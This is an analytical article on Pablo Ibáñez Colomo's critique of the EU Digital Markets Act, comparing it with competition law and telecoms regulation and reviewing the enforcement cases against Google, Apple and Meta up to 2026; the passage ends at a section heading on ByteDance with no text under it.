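# Pablo Ibáñez Colomo's legal and institutional analysis of the Digital Markets Act

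## The draft Digital Markets Act compared with competition law and telecoms regulation

The Digital Markets Act (DMA) is a European Union regulation that imposes fixed duties on the largest digital platforms, such as Google's search engine and Apple's app store. The European Commission, the EU's executive and competition authority, proposed it on 15 December 2020. The European Parliament and the Council adopted it on 14 September 2022 as Regulation (EU) 2022/1925. Its stated aims are fairness between the platforms and the businesses that depend on them, and contestability, the extent to which rivals can enter a market and challenge the firms already there.

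Pablo Ibáñez Colomo, a law professor at the London School of Economics, wrote one of the early legal analyses of the proposal. He posted a draft online in February 2021, and the final version, *The draft digital markets act* (2021), appeared later that year in the Journal of European Competition Law and Practice. He is a joint general editor of that journal, a member of the UK's Competition Appeal Tribunal and co-editor of the competition law blog Chillin'Competition, according to his LSE profile, *Pablo Ibáñez Colomo*.

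Ibáñez Colomo compares the draft with two older bodies of EU law, competition law and telecoms regulation. Much of the comparison concerns who bears what he calls the burden of intervention, the task of justifying a change in how a firm does business and working out what that change should be.

### Gatekeepers and their obligations

The DMA binds only gatekeepers, the firms that the Commission has designated under it. eucrim's *Overview of the Latest DMA Developments* describes them as large platforms that provide an important gateway between business users and consumers. Designation rests mainly on numerical thresholds and applies to specific services. Alphabet, Google's parent company, is a gatekeeper for Google Search and several other products. The first six gatekeepers, designated in September 2023, were Alphabet, Amazon, Apple, ByteDance, Meta and Microsoft, according to a European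 Parliament resolution on enforcement (2026).

The draft Act covered only eight kinds of service, which it called core platform services, including search engines, social networks, operating systems and cloud computing. De Streel and Larouche (2021), in *The European Digital Markets Act proposal*, explain that the Commission chose them because they combine extreme economies of scale, strong network effects (a service becomes more valuable as more people use it), users who find it hard to leave, and advantages from data. The draft left out Netflix because a video streaming service does not stand between two groups of customers in the way a marketplace does.

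Articles 5, 6 and 7 set out a gatekeeper's duties. The rules in Article 5 need little elaboration. For example, a gatekeeper may not combine a user's personal data across its services without consent, and it must let app developers tell customers about cheaper offers elsewhere. The content of the Article 6 duties depends much more on the product. These duties include the ban on favouring one's own services in search rankings and the duty to let other firms' devices and software work with an operating system. Article 7 requires the largest messaging services to connect with smaller ones on request. All three articles bind gatekeepers directly, but for Articles 6 and 7 the Commission may also adopt a specification decision setting out what a particular gatekeeper must do.

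Lawyers call these per se obligations, because they apply without proof that the conduct harms competition in the particular case.

### What an authority must prove under Article 102

Article 102 of the Treaty on the Functioning of the European Union (TFEU) prohibits a dominant firm from abusing its position. Dominance itself is lawful, so the competition authority has to build a case in stages.

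A competition authority first defines a market, usually by asking which products customers treat as substitutes, and then shows that the firm has enough power there to act largely independently of its rivals and customers. Next it must identify conduct that departs from "competition on the merits", the EU courts' phrase for competing by means such as a lower price or a better product. It must also show that the conduct can restrict competition in the actual circumstances of the market, although it need not wait until a rival has closed. The firm may reply that the conduct was objectively necessary, or that it produced efficiencies that outweigh the harm and benefit consumers. If that defence fails, the authority can fine the firm and order it to stop the conduct.

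The DMA's defenders complain that this procedure is too slow and too narrow in reach. Teresa Ribera, the European Commission's executive vice-president responsible for competition, said in New York on 17 September 2026 that traditional enforcement "could sometimes come late" in digital markets, and that this was why the EU needed rules set in advance. Bostoen (2023), in *Understanding the Digital Markets Act*, traces the new platform laws to the idea that competition law is too narrow, by design or through the way judges have read it, and so leaves harmful conduct alone. Only the second complaint really calls for a new law, because more staff and firmer deadlines might cure slowness but would not widen a prohibition that is too narrow.

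Alfonso Lamadrid, a competition lawyer who writes on the same blog as Ibáñez Colomo, disputed the complaint about reach two days after the proposal came out. In Chillin'Competition's *10 Comments on the Commission's DMA Proposal* (2020), he pointed out that the Commission had won almost all its cases in court, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that legal limits were holding it back. His point is fair for the cases the Commission brought, but weaker for those it never opened because they looked too hard to prove.

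### Three regimes side by side

In a post announcing the paper, Chillin'Competition's *NEW PAPER* (2021), Ibáñez Colomo begins his comparison with method. EU competition law requires a case-by-case assessment in context, which the draft would replace with a list of obligations for a class of firms. Under Article 102, a practice can be lawful for one dominant firm and abusive for another, depending on its effect on the market, whereas the DMA forbids the practice to every gatekeeper whose service falls within the rule.

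Ibáñez Colomo's second claim is that the draft puts a gatekeeper, from the outset and with no infringement found, in a position comparable to that of a firm that has already been found to infringe competition law. Such a firm must end the conduct, devise a way of complying and satisfy the authority that it works. The comparison describes well who has to do this work, but it is limited because the Commission must still establish a breach of the DMA before it can impose a fine for one.

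Ibáñez Colomo thinks the draft DMA resembles telecoms regulation only superficially. Both regimes impose duties in advance on powerful firms that control bottlenecks, which are markets that others must go through to reach customers. His reasons for seeing the resemblance as superficial depend on how the telecoms rules work.

When Europe opened its telephone monopolies to competition, the former monopolists still owned the wires. EU law therefore let national regulators force them to share the wires. To do so, a regulator must show that barriers to entry are high and lasting, that the market is not moving towards effective competition, and that competition law alone would not be enough. It must also define the market, find that an operator has "significant market power" (in substance, dominance), and choose remedies proportionate to the problem. It must then notify the Commission, which can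 object.

In January 2024, for example, the Commission told Malta's regulator that it had serious doubts about draft measures for access to the fixed network of GO, an operator the regulator had found to hold significant market power. Its first reason, according to the European Commission's *EC Comments Letter*, was that the regulator had not supplied enough evidence of a problem at retail level to justify keeping the regulation in place. Even after finding market power, the regulator still had to show that customers needed the intervention.

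Ibáñez Colomo writes that the telecoms regime is expressly biased against intervention. The draft DMA has no such bias. He adds that lawmakers conceived the telecoms rules as temporary, to apply only until competition law alone would govern the sector, whereas nothing in the draft suggests that the DMA's rules are temporary.

Ibáñez Colomo considers the burden of intervention the most important difference. In telecoms regulation, the authority must show that a measure is necessary and proportionate, whereas under the draft DMA the gatekeeper must define how it will comply with Article 5 and, above all, Article 6.

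The contrast seems to merit the weight Ibáñez Colomo gives it on bias and burden, but on duration it is weaker in practice than on paper. The Commission's list of telecoms markets that presumptively need regulation did shrink, much as intended, from 18 in 2003 to two in 2020. But the telecoms regime is more than twenty years old, and Oxera's *Decoding the Digital Networks Act* (2026) treats the future of the market-power rules as one of the main questions in the Commission's latest telecoms proposal, a draft of 209 articles. The DMA has no closing date, but it requires the Commission to review periodically whether each gatekeeper still qualifies, so a firm can leave the regime.

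Defenders of the Act can also reply that lawmakers met the burden of justifying intervention once and for all when they wrote the obligations. De Streel and Larouche describe the DMA in roughly this way, as stylised regulation that generalises from available data and past enforcement instead of analysing each market afresh. The strength of this reply depends on how similar the gatekeepers are. A rule drawn from a case about one company's search engine may fit that company well but fit a different business model badly. A firm with that different model has no opportunity to argue that its conduct does no harm and that the duty should therefore not apply.

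Ibáñez Colomo also concluded that these choices would give the Commission wide leeway to decide whom the regime covers and what the duties mean, because the draft's concepts are meant to be independent of those that courts have developed in competition law. He found it hard to see what would constrain the Commission, and he thought the design discouraged firms from going to court.

Lawmakers changed the draft that Ibáñez Colomo analysed before the Act came into force. They added web browsers and virtual assistants to the core platform services, bringing the total to ten, and wrote a new Article 7 on messaging. They also extended the ban on self-preferencing in ranking to the crawling and indexing that come before it. The change that matters most for his argument is in Article 8(1). The draft required a gatekeeper's compliance measures to be effective, while the final text requires the gatekeeper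 to "ensure and demonstrate" compliance. A separate article requires it to report on how it does so. These duties shift the burden of intervention further in the direction he had described.

Specification decisions are a slight exception because the Commission does the design work itself, though it still does not have to show that the duty is needed. Real Instituto Elcano's *Resolving trilemma of digital platform interoperability regulation* (2026), a policy paper on the duties to make products work together, recommends using such detailed prescription only as a last resort and letting requests from other firms start the process.

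### Google's search results under both regimes

The Commission has now pursued Google's treatment of its own services under both competition law and the Digital Markets Act, which allows an unusually direct comparison of the two. Self-preferencing is a form of leveraging, which Copenhagen Economics' *Self preferencing in digital markets* (2026) defines as using a dominant position in one market to restrict competition or gain power in an adjacent one.

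The first case, *Google Shopping*, concerned price comparison. The Commission defined separate markets for general search and comparison shopping, country by country, and established that Google dominated general search. It showed that Google placed its own shopping results, with pictures, at or near the top of the page, and that its algorithms tended to demote rival comparison sites but did not apply to its own service. To assess the effects, the Commission gathered evidence on how users click, how much traffic rivals lost, and whether they could replace it from other sources. It also had to address Google's defence that the design improved search for users.

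In June 2017 the European Commission fined Google €2.42 billion. The General Court, the EU's lower court, upheld the fine in November 2021 but annulled the finding of harmful effects in general search, leaving only the one for comparison shopping. The Court of Justice dismissed Google's final appeal in September 2024, adding that whether a dominant firm breaks the law by favouring its own products depends on the circumstances. Ibáñez Colomo was already wary of treating the practice as an offence in itself in 2020, when a paper of his called self-preferencing "yet another epithet in need of limiting principles".

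Under Article 6(5) of the DMA, a gatekeeper may not rank its own services more favourably than similar third-party services, whatever the circumstances, and it must apply transparent, fair and non-discriminatory conditions to ranking. On 23 July 2026 the European Commission decided in *Case DMA.100193* that Alphabet was in breach. According to *Google faces cease and desist orders on nine services*, in the trade publication PPC Land, the Commission tested whether Alphabet offers a service distinct from its search engine that appears on or alongside the search results, whether third parties offer similar services that also appear there, and whether Alphabet treats its own service more favourably.

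| | *Google Shopping* (Article 102) | Google Search (Article 6(5) DMA) |
|---|---|---|
| Commission opens proceedings | 30 November 2010 | 25 March 2024 |
| Formal objections or preliminary findings | 15 April 2015 | 19 March 2025 |
| Decision | 27 June 2017 | 23 July 2026 |
| Time from opening to decision | about 79 months | about 28 months |
| Google services at issue | one | nine |
| Proof of market, dominance and effects | required | not required |
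| Fine | €2.42 billion | €460 million |

The DMA route was much faster, though the standard of proof explains only part of the gap. In the earlier case, the Commission spent a long time trying and failing to negotiate a settlement with Google, and by 2024 it had more than a decade's experience of Google's results pages. The DMA case still took 28 months, more than twice the Act's 12-month target. However, the second decision covers flights, trains, hotels, maps, translation, sport and games as well as shopping, and nine investigations like *Google Shopping* would have taken a very long time.

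The decision also shows that the obligations replace only part of case-by-case assessment. The Commission no longer examines whether the conduct does harm, but it still analyses particular products in detail. According to PPC Land, Alphabet objected that the Commission had no evidence of harm to rival search services, suppliers or users, and the Commission replied that it had no duty to look for any, even when judging how serious the breach was. The decision still runs to 153 pages, and much of the dispute was about definitions, especially when a box on the results page stops being part of a search engine and becomes a separate service. For shopping or hotels, the Commission's answer is that this happens once users can filter and compare competing offers on the page with a view to a transaction. It also treats a solitaire game that Google coded itself as a separate service, because playing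 it has nothing to do with searching the internet.

The Google cases illustrate Ibáñez Colomo's point about the starting position, although he made it years before the DMA case. In 2017 the Commission ordered Google to treat rival shopping services equally and let it choose the method. In 2026 it did the same under the DMA. According to PPC Land, Alphabet may either give similar services the same prominence as its own or take that prominence away from its own. Under Article 102, Google had to redesign its results only after the Commission had proved an abuse, whereas the DMA duty applied from 7 March 2024, before the Commission had opened an investigation.

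Leaving the design to the firm also creates work for the authority. Google says it put forward more than 40 solutions for Article 6(5) alone, and its representatives met the Commission ten times on the subject between April 2024 and July 2025. On the day of the decision, a group of industry bodies welcomed it but complained, in CER's *Joint Industry Statement* (2026), that how compliance would work in practice was still unresolved. Lamadrid had warned in 2020 of continually renewed investigations and disputes over remedies. Enforcement under Article 102 has had similar problems. PPC Land reports that a Stockholm court, in a damages case brought by Klarna, found that the abuse in *Google Shopping* had never stopped.

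The DMA case has moved on to compliance. The Commission gave Google 60 days to comply or face periodic penalties of up to 5% of its worldwide turnover, according to the European Commission's *Commission fines Google €890 million for breaches of the Digital Markets Act* (2026). The €890 million total includes a separate fine over the Google Play app store. The Commission described the changes Google was already testing for free shopping, hotel and flight results as substantial progress, and was still assessing those for shopping ads and sport. *Google Search is being forced to change* (Mehta, 2026) reports that on 8 September 2026 Google began changing its European results so that rival specialist services such as Booking.com can appear ahead of its own. Google warned that users would get a worse product, but *Google made EU search worse, and announced it* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that every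 figure behind that warning came from Google itself. Google's appeal later that month, covered in Euronews' *Google appeals EU data-sharing order, warns of 'irreversible harm'* (2026), concerns a different DMA decision, on sharing search data with rivals.

### Whether the DMA is competition law

Lamadrid's post is the bluntest statement of the view that the DMA is competition law in another form, calling the proposal "a new competition regime under the guise of regulation". He argued that the Commission could act against the same practices as in its pending cases and impose the same sanctions, without defining markets, showing likely effects or carrying the burden of proof. He disclosed that his clients included companies the rules might cover.

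*The Proposed EU Digital Markets Act*, an article in the journal European Company Law, takes the opposite view. It classes the DMA as sector-specific regulation that applies in advance, a special law alongside the general competition rules, and stresses that the DMA gives smaller competitors positive rights. On that reading, the lack of a need to prove harm is a normal feature of regulation rather than a shortcut, just as a speed limit applies to a driver on an empty road.

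The Google case depended partly on how the DMA is classified. Alphabet argued that a rival service is "similar" only if users see it as an alternative, which is how competition lawyers define a market. The Commission rejected this test. According to PPC Land, it reasoned that the DMA has a different aim from competition law and that lawmakers had deliberately left market definition out of it. The Commission therefore took "similar" to refer to a service's tasks and functions. Ibáñez Colomo had noted that the draft's concepts were independent of competition law and had expected this to give the Commission more discretion, as it did here.

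Ibáñez Colomo does not fully agree with either view. He accepted that the draft departs from competition law in method and burden, but his 2021 post left open whether fairness and contestability can, as a matter of law, have a meaning independent of the EU treaties and the system of undistorted competition they establish. If they cannot, the courts could return to parts of the older case law when they interpret the Act.

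In a later post on Article 102, Ibáñez Colomo wrote of a "trend towards regulatory-like intervention" within competition law itself, and he develops the theme in his book *The new EU competition law* (2023). The further that trend goes, the more alike the two regimes he compared in 2021 become. They still differ considerably, at least on self-preferencing. Even after the Court of Justice's ruling of September 2024, an authority relying on Article 102 must prove that the circumstances make the practice abusive, whereas under Article 6(5) of the Digital Markets Act it need not.

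## Whether the obligations can open up digital markets

The Act lets the Commission intervene without proving harm, which makes intervention easier but not necessarily effective. In October 2021, while the Parliament and the Council were still negotiating the Act, Ibáñez Colomo argued that much of the intervention would not work. His two-part post on Chillin'Competition, *Will the DMA deliver on its promises?* (2021), discusses first the economics of the markets and then the work of applying the rules. He expected the Act to underdeliver "by design" and worried that people would blame the regulator for failing at something no regulator could do.

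### Three goals and the natural-monopoly argument

Ibáñez Colomo regarded fairness and contestability as aspirations rather than working principles, so in the first Chillin'Competition post he looked for the practical goals behind Articles 5 and 6. He identified three: stopping gatekeepers from leveraging their power into neighbouring markets, shifting profits from gatekeepers to the firms around them, and creating competition inside the bottlenecks, for example by giving Google serious rivals in general search.

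Ibáñez Colomo called shifting profits arguably the Act's most important aim. A duty to allow apps from outside Apple's store, for instance, weakens Apple's ability to charge commission. A ban on parity clauses, which booking sites use to stop hotels from charging less elsewhere, lets a hotel find customers through a site and then undercut it. Utility regulators have prevented leveraging and moved profits around for decades, so he accepted that the Act could do both, but he saw no consensus on whether it should.

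Ibáñez Colomo considered competition inside the bottleneck impossible or nearly impossible wherever the market is a natural monopoly, meaning that one firm can serve it more cheaply than two or more could. If C(a) is the cost of serving a users, the condition is that C(a + b) < C(a) + C(b) for any split of the users.

Suppose a service costs €100 million a year to run, plus €1 for each user. One firm with 50 million users spends €150 million, or €3 a user. Two firms with 25 million users each spend a total of €250 million, or €5 a user, and an entrant with 5 million spends €21 a user. Network effects and data add to the entrant's disadvantage, so a new digital platform often costs more per user to run and is also worse to use.

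Ibáñez Colomo argues that a legal duty does not change this, and that competition law has the same limit. He wrote that this is why dominance is lawful and why merger control has a defence for the purchase of a failing rival. An authority can have a limited effect, for instance by acting against exclusivity contracts that speed up concentration. Real competition in such a market has to come from technological and economic change, which may shrink the bottleneck. Regulation can accompany that change.

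The argument is sound where its premise holds, which has to be checked market by market. General search probably fits the premise well. Browsers fit it less well, since a browser's strength on a phone owes a lot to being preinstalled. Until 2024 the iPhone had a single app store because Apple allowed no other, not because of cost. Some of the duties are also meant to reduce the advantage of size. Article 6(11) makes Google share search data with rival search engines, and Article 7 on messaging resembles the interconnection rules that let customers of a small telephone company call everyone else. If these duties worked, they would change one of the features that Ibáñez Colomo thought regulation could not change.

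### Browsers, app stores and search since 2024

The European Commission published its first statutory review of the Act on 28 April 2026, about two years after the obligations took effect. The supporting evidence, in its *Commission Staff Working Document* (2026), is mostly about changes that gatekeepers made to their products and much less about what rivals gained.

| Market | What gatekeepers changed | Evidence on rivals |
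|---|---|---|
| Browsers | Apple and Alphabet show users a list of browsers to choose from | Aloha reported a 250% surge in new users; Firefox's daily users on iOS doubled in Germany and France |
| App stores | Apple lets other app stores onto iPhones and iPads | At least five stores opened; public figures on their users are scarce |
| Search | Google offers rival search engines a licence to its search data | No meaningful uptake |
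| Messaging | Meta opened WhatsApp and Messenger to other services | Two start-ups, BirdyChat and Haiket, connected to WhatsApp in November 2025 |
| Data transfer | Gatekeepers built tools for moving personal data to other firms | About 40 outside firms use them |

The browser figures come from the companies that benefit, and none of them is a market share. A browser that doubles its users may still have only 2% of the total. Even Mozilla, which makes Firefox, has argued that Apple's changes failed to produce meaningful browser competition. It did so in a November 2026 open letter to the Commission's president, together with Shopify and a coalition representing up to 55,000 businesses and organisations, as reported by Charlton (2026) in *Coalition of 55,000 EU Businesses Challenges Apple*.

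Apple's contracts no longer require other browsers to run on its own browser engine, the software that turns a page's code into what appears on the screen. But users still have no rival engine to choose. Makers of rival engines told the European Commission that technical and contractual barriers still kept them out.

For app stores, the best evidence of an effect on users comes from Epic Games, which tracked how many people gave up while installing its store. The share fell from 65% to 25% after Apple simplified the process in July 2025, during a Commission investigation. Epic has long opposed Apple in court, but the drop is large and its timing matches Apple's change. Epic's figures don't measure whether Apple's share of app sales fell or whether developers now pay less.

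The natural-monopoly argument should apply most strongly to search, where the obligations have the weakest record. But rival search engines said they wanted the data and found the set too narrow, the anonymisation too damaging and the terms, including price, in need of improvement, so their refusal may show that the remedy was bad rather than that the market cannot support them. In January 2026 the Commission opened the proceedings that led to the data-sharing decision Google is now appealing.

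AI chatbots that search the web will make it harder to judge later whether the Act has opened up digital markets. The Commission acknowledges that they affect how it should assess the choice screens. If Google's position weakens because people ask a chatbot instead, the cause would be the technological change that Ibáñez Colomo expected to bring competition, and little of the effect could be attributed to the Act.

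There is stronger evidence on shifting profits, though it is awkward for the Act's supporters. Booking.com dropped its parity clauses, but hotel associations complain that its algorithms still make it hard for hotels to charge less elsewhere. Google's early changes to its results pages moved traffic. Trade associations reported that some retailers lost 40–50% of their unpaid visits and that small hotels lost 20–30% of web traffic or direct sales. They said the changes favoured comparison and booking services, some of which are gatekeepers themselves. These figures come from interested parties, but they suggest that a regulator can take business away from a gatekeeper without being able to choose who gets it.

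### Remedies as the hard part

In the second Chillin'Competition post, Ibáñez Colomo argued that proof is "just an amuse-bouche" in digital cases, in reply to those who blame the burden of proof for slow Article 102 cases. The hard work comes afterwards, in redesigning a product, changing how a firm earns money and dividing the profits differently. The Act goes straight to that stage, so it does not remove the main difficulty. He wrote that some of the Article 6 duties would each need their own regulatory framework, and he cited the 179 pages of the EU's telecoms code to show the size of the task.

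Supporters of the Act hoped that its duties would be self-executing, meaning that gatekeepers would adapt without detailed orders. Ibáñez Colomo called this hope the "Paulo Coelho School of Regulation", after the novelist's line that the universe helps those who want something enough. His counter-example was New Zealand, which opened its telephone market in the late 1980s and relied on general competition law and the courts to settle the terms on which new companies could connect to the old monopoly's network. One dispute over those terms reached the Privy Council in London, which ruled in 1994. New Zealand's Parliament abandoned this approach in 2001 and created a telecoms commissioner.

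Apple provides the fullest test so far. Article 6(7) requires it to give other firms' devices and software free and effective access. Six months after the duty took effect, the Commission opened two proceedings to specify what Apple had to do, and it adopted a decision in each on 19 March 2025. The Commission presented the decisions as assistance to Apple in its press release, *Commission provides guidance under Digital Markets Act* (2025). It did not find Apple in breach, but Apple must comply with the decisions.

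One decision covers nine features that connect an iPhone to other devices, including notifications on a smartwatch, automatic switching of headphones between devices, and alternatives to AirDrop, Apple's system for sending files to a nearby device. The solutions Apple provides must be free, as effective as those it uses itself, and no more cumbersome for the user. When Apple improves a feature for its own products, it must also offer the improvement to others. The European Commission's *Apple specification proceedings* sets out a separate timetable for each feature, running to June 2027 for one part of audio switching. The decision also names the version of the technical standard that Apple must support for one type of direct Wi-Fi connection.

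The other decision regulates how Apple handles requests from developers for access to further features:

| Step | Time limit |
|---|---|
| Apple decides whether a request is eligible | 20 working days |
| Apple sends a project plan | 40 working days |
| Apple develops the solution | 6, 12 or 18 months, depending on complexity |
| Apple releases it to the public | 24 months in total at most |
| Developer appeals a rejection | 15 working days |
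| Apple's review board decides the appeal | 30 working days |
| Independent conciliation, if the developer still disagrees | 3 months |

If the developer is a small or medium-sized firm, Apple pays for the conciliation. If Apple withdraws a solution, it must keep supporting it for at least three major releases of the operating system. These rules are very close to the terms a telecoms regulator writes for access to a network. Ibáñez Colomo's forecast that some duties would need much more than "further specification" looks right here after only a year.

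Apple objected that the rules were bad for its products and users. It said it had already met its obligations and had put up to 500 engineers on the work, according to MacRumors' *Apple Says New EU Interoperability Rules 'Bad for Our Products'* (2025). Ribera answered that the Commission was simply implementing the law and giving Apple and developers certainty. Apple asked the General Court to annul both decisions in May 2025, and the cases were still pending in April 2026.

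Apple had also disputed the legality of Article 6(7) itself in its earlier challenge to its designation, according to the European Commission's *Annual report on the implementation of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026). The General Court dismissed Apple's actions against its designation on 8 July 2026 (Xinhua, *EU court upholds decision designating Apple as gatekeeper under Digital Markets Act*, 2026). In *European Court*, written for the Electronic Frontier Foundation, a digital rights group, Budington (2026) took the ruling to mean that Apple cannot escape its interoperability duty.

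In response to the orders, Apple had opened several of the nine features by December 2025, including simplified pairing and faster Wi-Fi links. It received 102 requests for other features between May and December 2025, and its 2026 compliance report lists solutions for 22. Alphabet, which then had no specification decision to follow, had received 57 public requests and released nothing in response. The comparison is rough because Android was more open to begin with, but it suggests that detailed orders open features that a general duty does not.

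A duty to share a feature on equal terms gives rivals nothing while the gatekeeper keeps that feature out of the EU, as Apple can still do. In June 2026, Apple announced that its new assistant, Siri AI, would not come to European iPhones and iPads. In a statement, *Due to DMA, Siri AI delayed in EU*, it blamed the DMA and said that regulators had accepted none of its proposals for supporting other assistants safely. This is Apple's own account of the talks, but the effect on rivals is the same whoever was to blame. European Mac users would get Siri AI because the Commission has not designated the Mac's operating system. The iPhone version had no release date (Stan, 2026, *For the second time, Apple Intelligence is delayed in Europe*) and was still missing in October (Godard, 2026, *iPhone, iPad, Mac : 10 fonctionnalités absentes en Europe en 2026*).

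### The fines on Apple and Meta

Ibáñez Colomo expected most of the difficulty to arise under Article 6. The Commission issued the first two fines on 23 April 2025 for breaches of Article 5, which lists the more straightforward obligations. It fined Apple €500 million for preventing developers from directing customers to cheaper offers outside the App Store, according to Digital Watch's *European Union reviews platform power in third annual Digital Markets Act report*.

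The European Commission fined Meta €200 million over its "consent or pay" model, under which Facebook and Instagram users had to either let Meta combine their personal data for advertising or pay a monthly subscription. The Commission found that Meta should also have offered an equivalent service that used less of their data.

Apple's case fits the claim about remedies well. The Commission had already pursued Apple under Article 102 for similar restrictions on music-streaming apps, and that case took almost four years from the opening of proceedings to the fine in March 2024. The DMA case reached a decision in 13 months, so the Act had shortened the part of the process that Ibáñez Colomo considered easy. But a year after the DMA decision, the Commission was still assessing whether Apple's revised terms complied.

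Apple understood what it meant to let developers advertise a cheaper price, so complexity does not seem to be the main obstacle here. The dispute was about conditions and money, including what Apple may charge when a sale takes place elsewhere. The Commission maintains that Apple may charge only a fee for introducing the customer to the developer. Even a clear rule can fail to be self-executing if complying with it costs the firm enough.

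Both companies have appealed, and their cases were pending in spring 2026. Since January 2026, Meta has offered a version with advertising that is less personalised. The Commission intends to evaluate this version once it is fully in place.

### Complaints and the 2026 review

Ibáñez Colomo's last forecast was of what he called perpetual grievances. The Article 6 duties are vague, with no end date and no obvious benchmark for success. A firm that benefits from them can therefore always argue that they do not yet go far enough, and he thought it would be hard to blame anyone for trying.

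Two weeks after the Apple decisions, the Free Software Foundation Europe objected in *DMA* (2025) to the long deadlines and the weak requirements on technical documentation. The digital rights network EDRi published *If the DMA is fit for purpose why are the gatekeepers winning?* (2026) two days after the 2026 review, blaming lax enforcement and political interference. The technology industry had the opposite objection and accused the Commission of ignoring harm to consumers and businesses, according to Brussels Signal's *Tech industry rejects EC’s ‘unbalanced’ evaluation on Digital Markets Act* (2026).

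The European Commission's *Review of Regulation (EU) 2022/1925* (2026) concluded that the Act is "fit for purpose" and needs no revision, although it has not reached its full potential. By then the Commission had opened seven non-compliance proceedings, of which two had ended in fines, one had closed without a finding of breach, and four were still running. The Commission also argued that competition law would have taken longer and cost more to achieve the same benefits, if it could have achieved them at all, and the Apple cases support its claim about speed.

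The review is less persuasive on whether markets have become more contestable. It relies heavily on gatekeepers' reports and on 290 consultation responses, which the Commission describes as mainly qualitative. The Commission's plans include a possible framework for assessing the Act's impact in a structured way. With this, it goes a considerable way towards accepting the point about benchmarks that Ibáñez Colomo made five years earlier.

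Continual complaints are weak evidence against a law, however, when some of them prove justified, as those about Apple's and Meta's terms did. Some disputes have also ended. The Commission closed its investigation of Apple's browser choice screen in April 2025 after Apple improved it, and the European consumer organisation BEUC welcomed the changes. On the same day, the Commission stopped applying the Act to Facebook Marketplace because too few businesses still used the service.

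Specification decisions also supply some of the missing yardsticks, since a developer can now check Apple's compliance against a deadline and against Apple's own products. They set no end point, because Apple is expected to design new features for interoperability from the start and the Commission will assess the request process within two years (Competition Wave, 2025). The yardstick may also vary between firms. Wolters Kluwer's *Keeping the gate* describes a later decision on Android as more flexible than the one on Apple because it lets Google run a certification scheme for five of the features, and Apple can now ask why it did not get the same treatment.

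### Weak enforcement or deliberate design

Tim Cowen, a barrister who has acted for clients in platform cases, replied to Ibáñez Colomo in the comments under the first Chillin'Competition post. He argued that digital markets became concentrated because authorities did not use their existing powers. In his view, they could have blocked acquisitions, ordered interim measures while cases were running, and required interoperability, as the Commission once did with Microsoft. He warned that the DMA would fail in the same way if nobody enforced it. The size of the fines gives his warning some support, since the Act allows up to 10% of worldwide turnover and Apple's €500 million fine was less than 0.2% of its turnover.

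Both explanations predict that markets will be concentrated today, so current concentration does not show which is right. Cowen's argument is stronger for the years before a market tipped to one firm, when an authority might have kept several in business, than for the years afterwards. A better test would be a market in which the gatekeeper has complied properly for some time. Apple's choice screen comes closest to providing this test. If Safari's share hardly changes over several years of neutral choice, it will be hard to blame weak enforcement of that duty, although users may simply prefer Safari.

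Tzanaki and Nowag (2026) offer a different defence in *The institutional framework of the Digital Markets Act*, where they regard the regime as deliberately slow and negotiated. They draw on the theory of responsive regulation, in which a regulator begins with persuasion and escalates only if persuasion fails. Under the DMA, a gatekeeper first polices itself through an internal compliance team whose head reports directly to the firm's management body. The gatekeeper and the Commission then cooperate, through informal dialogue or a specification decision, and punishment is the last resort. Dialogue with gatekeepers, rivals and users helps the Commission make up for knowing less about the products than the firms do. Tzanaki and Nowag think this open procedure balances the closed list of obligations.

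Dialogue has led Alphabet to stop requiring a Gmail address to set up an Android phone, and Apple and Alphabet to develop a joint tool for moving data between their phones. These changes cost the firms relatively little, whereas dialogue did not settle the disputes over Apple's commission, Meta's advertising or Google's search results pages.

Tzanaki and Nowag disagree with Ibáñez Colomo less than it might appear. If the Act relies on dialogue and specification, its duties are not self-executing, which was his point against its more hopeful supporters. Tzanaki and Nowag also acknowledge that the Commission has wide discretion over when to move from dialogue to coercion. The cooperation is rather one-sided, since a gatekeeper may request a specification decision but none had done so by April 2026, though several complained that the rules were unclear. One likely reason is that a request does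 not suspend the duty to comply, so a firm can be in breach while it waits for instructions.

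## Gatekeeper designation and review by the courts

Firms can challenge the Commission's decisions under the Digital Markets Act in the EU courts. The first judgments concern designation, after which a gatekeeper has six months to comply with its obligations. Ibáñez Colomo had used the Act's definition of a gatekeeper as his example of a concept that might do little to constrain the Commission.

### How a firm becomes a gatekeeper

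Article 3(1) sets three conditions, and a firm must meet all of them. They are broadly worded, so Article 3(2) attaches figures to each. If a firm reaches the figures, the law presumes that it meets the condition. The General Court (2024) set out both parts in its ruling on TikTok:

| Condition in Article 3(1) | Figures that trigger the presumption in Article 3(2) |
|---|---|
| Significant impact on the internal market | EU turnover of at least €7.5 billion in each of the last three financial years, or a market value of at least €75 billion in the last one; and the same core platform service in at least three member states |
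| A core platform service that is an important gateway for businesses to reach end users | At least 45 million monthly end users and 10,000 yearly business users in the EU in the last financial year |
| An entrenched and durable position, now or foreseeably soon | The same user figures in each of the last three financial years |

None of these figures is a market share, so the Commission doesn't have to define a market.

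A firm that reaches the thresholds must notify the Commission within two months, and the Commission then has 45 working days to decide. Under Article 3(5), the firm may argue in its notification that, exceptionally, it does not meet the conditions despite its size. Wolters Kluwer's *Take a Big Basket, Everyone Looks Small*, a commentary on the TikTok case, describes three possible outcomes. The Commission can accept the argument outright, as it did for Samsung's web browser in 2023, reject it and designate the firm, or open a market investigation. Every service investigated on this ground has escaped designation, including Apple's iMessage and Microsoft's Bing and Edge. Firms therefore have good reason to want an investigation, although the Commission may have opened them only where it already expected to agree.

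Under Article 3(8), the Commission can designate a firm that falls below the quantitative thresholds if it finds, after a market investigation, that the firm meets the three conditions. This is called qualitative designation. The Commission considers factors such as network effects, data advantages, and how hard users find it to leave. It cannot rely on a presumption, so it has to show that the conditions are met. It designated the iPad's operating system this way in April 2024 and has used the same route to examine Amazon's and Microsoft's cloud services.

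### What could limit the Commission

In his 2021 post on Chillin'Competition, Ibáñez Colomo had little doubt that the EU courts could review both the designation of a gatekeeper and the definition of its Article 6 duties. But if the Act's concepts are separate from those of competition law, judges cannot rely on decades of rulings on dominance to decide when a service stops being an "important gateway". He also expected firms to sue less often than they do under competition law or telecoms regulation.

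Ibáñez Colomo saw the right to effective judicial review, guaranteed by the EU's Charter of Fundamental Rights, as one possible source of limits on the authority's power. A court can review a decision only if the authority has explained which facts it relied on and why they matter, so even a very broad power comes with a duty to give reasons that a judge can check.

Ibáñez Colomo's concern about the Commission's leeway is weaker for firms above the thresholds, because the Commission has little choice about whether to designate them. It has more freedom under Article 3(8) and in deciding what counts as a single service and whose users to count. The court cases came after his analysis and allow both points to be tested.

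### ByteDance and the standard for rebuttal

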